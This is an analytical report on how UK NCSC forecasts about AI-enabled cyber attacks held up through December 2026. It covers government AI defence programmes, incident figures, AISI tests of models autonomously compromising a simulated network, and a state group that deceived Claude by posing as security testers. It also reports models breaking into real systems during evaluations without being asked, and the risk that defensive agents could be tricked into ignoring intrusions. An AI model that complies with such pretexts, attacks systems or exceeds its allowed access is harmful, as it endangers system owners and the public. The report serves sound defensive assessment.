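The government has three programmes meant to secure the possible advantage. Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government networks. Officials planned it as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems. By the time of the review, it had found "hundreds of potential security issues" there, some of them critical. In December, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) put the total at more than 1,300 across 18 departments, an average of over 70 each.

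Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported that by June departments had already found more than 400 vulnerabilities in hackathons with frontier models. Both results show that AI can find large numbers of flaws in real government systems. How much safer the departments are depends on how serious the flaws were and how quickly staff fixed them.

The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre, is to extend this kind of search beyond government to critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It will build on existing NCSC projects and could help smaller organisations that can't afford their own searches, but system owners will still have to make most of the repairs.

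Cyber Shield is the most ambitious of the three. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described a blueprint for it in a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, and the NCSC published its plans on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek. The plans involve "red" agents that look for weaknesses as an attacker would and "blue" agents that defend. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a system that would first identify vulnerabilities and threats and later move towards repairing flaws automatically.

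The critic in SecurityBrief UK complained that the July plan had "no timeline, no budget" and that parts of it depended on research not yet done. By November the first phase had £60 million. Martin says the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build agents that work inside organisations across the country. The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. This is a sensible start because an agent that wrongly blocks a connection usually does less lasting harm than one that installs a faulty repair, although a wrong block could still be serious in a hospital or a power station.

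The £130 million for the NERV Centre and Cyber Shield's first phase is modest for programmes with national aims. It comes to about $173 million at the exchange rate Martin used, while AsiaOne reports that a single cyber attack in 2025 directly cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million.

Cyber Shield's agents will be AI systems connected to important networks, so the NCSC's 2025 warning about a larger attack surface also applies to them. An attacker might trick an agent into ignoring an intrusion or blocking legitimate traffic. If many organisations used the same agent, the same trick might work against all of them.

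## How the judgments have held up

Four of the NCSC's judgments on AI are specific enough to compare with events up to early December 2026. The judgment that AI would speed up familiar methods of attack has held up best. The forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely by 2027 is still open, but it looks much less likely to prove correct than it did in May 2025. The other two concern the number of attacks and the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw, and both are hard to test with public figures.

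### More and worse attacks

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. Yearly incident counts are the natural figures to check this against, especially the counts of nationally significant incidents (the top three of six severity categories).

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents | Category 2 (highly significant) |
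|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% | – |

*AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) is the source of the 2026 figures but has none for category 2. The 2025 figures, which include no category 1 emergency, come from Infosecurity Magazine, as do the last two counts for 2024. The first two come from the 2024 review.

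Nationally significant incidents more than doubled and then fell by about 60%. The number of incidents that needed support hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the rise came almost entirely from officials placing a larger share in the top three categories. Either the attacks in 2025 were unusually serious or officials graded them more severely. The attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover make the first explanation credible, but three attacks can't account for 115 extra incidents.

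In its 2026 review, the NCSC does not comment on the fall, according to Hinton. It does caution that incident reporting "does not follow a simple year-on-year trend", and that past peaks often tracked a small number of very significant incidents. That could explain a jump of this size if, for example, one flaw in a popular product led to separate incidents at dozens of organisations. The NCSC also thinks its Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, probably prevented some incidents. Hinton asked whether the NCSC had measured 2025 and 2026 in the same way but had received no reply when the article appeared, so a change in the counting remains possible.

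TechRound reported that Horne told the NCSC's Glasgow conference in April 2026 that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed "fairly steady", which adds to the doubt. But at the 2025 rate of 17 a month, the NCSC would have passed 80 before the end of January, so on the review's figures the number had already fallen a long way by then. TechRound may have misunderstood him, since it quotes only two words of the remark and misdates the 2025 review by a year. Otherwise, Horne was probably using a different measure, or officials later downgraded many incidents.

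In June, Horne said, according to RUSI, that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026. Nine of those months fall within the latest review's year, for which the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents in all sectors. Both figures can be right if most of the 200 were minor or hit suppliers. But an incident that poses a considerable risk to essential services qualifies as category 3, and so as nationally significant, which makes the gap surprisingly wide.

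Even consistent counting would not show whether the forecast was right, because the NCSC predicted more attacks than there would have been without AI, and nobody knows that number. The forecast could be right despite the fall if AI turned what would have been 50 incidents into 80, and the rise in 2025 doesn't support it if that year would have brought 204 incidents anyway. The two-year forecast also ended in January 2026, less than five months into the latest reporting year, so most of that year falls outside it.

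The forecast cannot be tested with these figures. It is probably true in the weak sense that some criminals sent more and better phishing emails than they would have without AI, but the incident counts don't show that.

### Old methods, used faster

The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, first for the period to 2025 and then for the period to 2027. The incidents in the latest review fit this forecast well. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. The NCSC's incident team did see attackers using AI tools, but Hinton reports that none of these uses made a new class of attack possible. The NCSC wrote that state-backed attackers had recently relied mostly on known vulnerabilities, rather than any "advanced, autonomous end-to-end AI attack".

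One reason is that sophisticated attackers "don't have to be sophisticated to gain access", according to the seventh lesson in the NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026), a part of the review on the 337 supported incidents. A state that can get in through an old flaw has no need to reveal its best AI tools, so the incidents may also understate what it could do.

Evidence that attackers were working faster, and in greater numbers, came later. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the day the review came out, Martin reported that experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since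 September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attacks hit several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

The statements are compatible, although the second, made within three weeks of the first, looks like a reversal. Victims often discover and report an attack weeks after it happens, so officials may not have known the full extent of the autumn's attacks by early November. The statements are also about different things. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI tools. The NCSC gave no number for its "marked rise", so it isn't clear how much of the increase was new activity.

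A Reuters survey of 16 cyber security, technology and insurance firms suggests that the total rose too. Many of the firms put the increase in breaches in October 2026 at between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Kroll's incidents were up 72% on October 2025 and Booz Allen Hamilton's were up 27%, while Cisco's were more than double its average for 2026. One ransomware gang told a victim who wanted to pay that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps hacked companies, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June.

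These firms sell help against attacks, they used different baselines, and their customer numbers may have grown. Still, it would be odd for so many to report a jump in the same month if nothing had happened.

Sophos and Huntress reported no change from the year before. Rapid7's count of incidents rose by 41%, but its vice president Christiaan Beek said the number of severe incidents had stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Beek was not responding to the NCSC, but his point applies to Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. That warning would be literally true, but much less frightening, if the rise were mostly in minor break-ins. By contrast, Terrell Cox, a vice president at Microsoft, saw increases "across the board" and thought the world was "just waking up to this".

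The attacks remained familiar. Johnson describes one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, as told by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider pass commands to a website's database. Attackers have used such flaws for decades, and a skilled person could have done the same, but with the agent this attacker didn't need that skill.

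The judgment has held up so far, but the period it covers has not ended. The evidence that attackers still use old methods is stronger than the evidence of a large rise in serious harm.

### Automated attacks, in tests and in practice

In 2024 the NCSC expected advanced uses of AI to be limited to groups with good data, expertise and money, and thought them unlikely before 2025. As far as the public record shows, the judgment about timing was correct. In May 2025 the NCSC added that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to be developed in the period to 2027, meaning a probability of 25 to 35%.

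Six months later, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a case that came close. It said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers had deceived the model by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

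Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to check its account. Some doubted that the attackers could have got so much more out of the model than ordinary users did. Even if Anthropic's account is right, the case does not fulfil the NCSC's forecast, because people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. It fits the NCSC's prediction of "human-machine teaming" well, though people did less of the work than that phrase suggests.

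Tests by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give more reason to doubt the forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models compromised this network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

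KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also reports that both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The NCSC's analysts' difficulty with the subject in 2025 is understandable, given that the people who built the network misjudged it so badly.

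The conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no login details, but a setup error gave them more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network.

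The NCSC responded the same day with its blog post on a "major step change". According to KBY Technologies, it wrote that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic standards. That phrase spans two bands of the yardstick, though the NCSC may have been avoiding the yardstick altogether. The NCSC also warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which includes its own assessment of May 2025, is now probably out of date.

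Real attacks have been less impressive than what the models did in the test. In the Argentine case, the agent reportedly got in through a common kind of flaw. Martin wrote that Artex, an attack framework used by both criminals and states, was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. "Used AI" is vague, and neither report establishes that software ran the whole attack.

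Models have also broken into real systems without any attacker ordering it. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases are good evidence that models can get into real systems, not only simulated ones, but they show little about what models could do against a well-defended target.

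Whether the forecast has already failed depends partly on the word "developed", which could literally cover an attack that a model carries out in a government laboratory. The analysts were plainly writing about attackers, though, and on that reading the forecast is still open. That may change soon. AISI's work suggests that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model, so they would then have roughly what AISI tested. A lag of four to six months from November 2026 would end in spring 2027, leaving at least seven months of that year for somebody to use such a model.

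If an event the analysts called "unlikely" happens, that alone will be weak evidence that they forecast badly. If they are well calibrated, events they call "unlikely" happen about 30% of the time. Suppose, as a hypothetical alternative, that they underrate AI so much that such events happen 60% of the time. A reader who began by giving the two views equal odds should move to two to one after one such event, a 67% probability that the analysts underrate AI. If they had called the event a "remote chance", at 5%, the same calculation would give twelve to one.

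Three "unlikely" events in a row would give eight to one only if they were independent. Events in AI forecasts rarely are, because one surprise about the speed of progress could cause all three.

The older expectation that only well-resourced groups would make advanced use of AI is harder to judge, because the NCSC never defined "advanced" precisely enough. Criminals now use cheap open models to run attacks largely through an agent, so the expectation has failed if that counts as advanced. It may still hold if the word means new techniques or evading good defences.

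### From published fix to exploit

The last judgment, from May 2025, was that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which by then was already down to days. That time had been falling since before capable AI models existed. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. A further fall would therefore fit the NCSC's judgment without showing that AI was the cause.

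The NCSC's publications from late 2026 bear on the judgment only indirectly. In its November post, the NCSC wrote that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In December it advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". The advice shows that the NCSC believes attackers have become faster, but it does not measure their speed.

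The lack of a matching rise in exploitation in early autumn is weaker evidence against the judgment than it might seem, because attackers can exploit flaws sooner without exploiting more of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makers fix 1,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 50 of them after an average of five days. The next year AI helps the makers fix 5,000, and attackers again exploit 50, but after an average of two days. The share of flaws exploited has fallen from 5% to 1% and the number has not risen, but people whose software has one of those 50 flaws have, on average, less than half as long to install the fix.

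Defenders may find it hard to match that speed. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can automate more freely. An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI tool a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal, and a faulty patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon noted that some board members would see little difference between that and an outage caused by an attacker, except that they can't reprimand the attacker. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

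Chismon's argument makes the review's claim of a "structural advantage" for defenders look too hopeful, at least in the short term. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice to patch within hours, which leaves people less time to check each fix. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cyber security director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. In the longer term, organisations that survive may have fewer old flaws and safer systems.

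The judgment on speed is probably right but not yet confirmed. A direct test would compare the dates of fixes with the dates of the first known attacks on the same flaws, year by year. To attribute any change to AI, investigators would also need to know how the attackers wrote their exploits.
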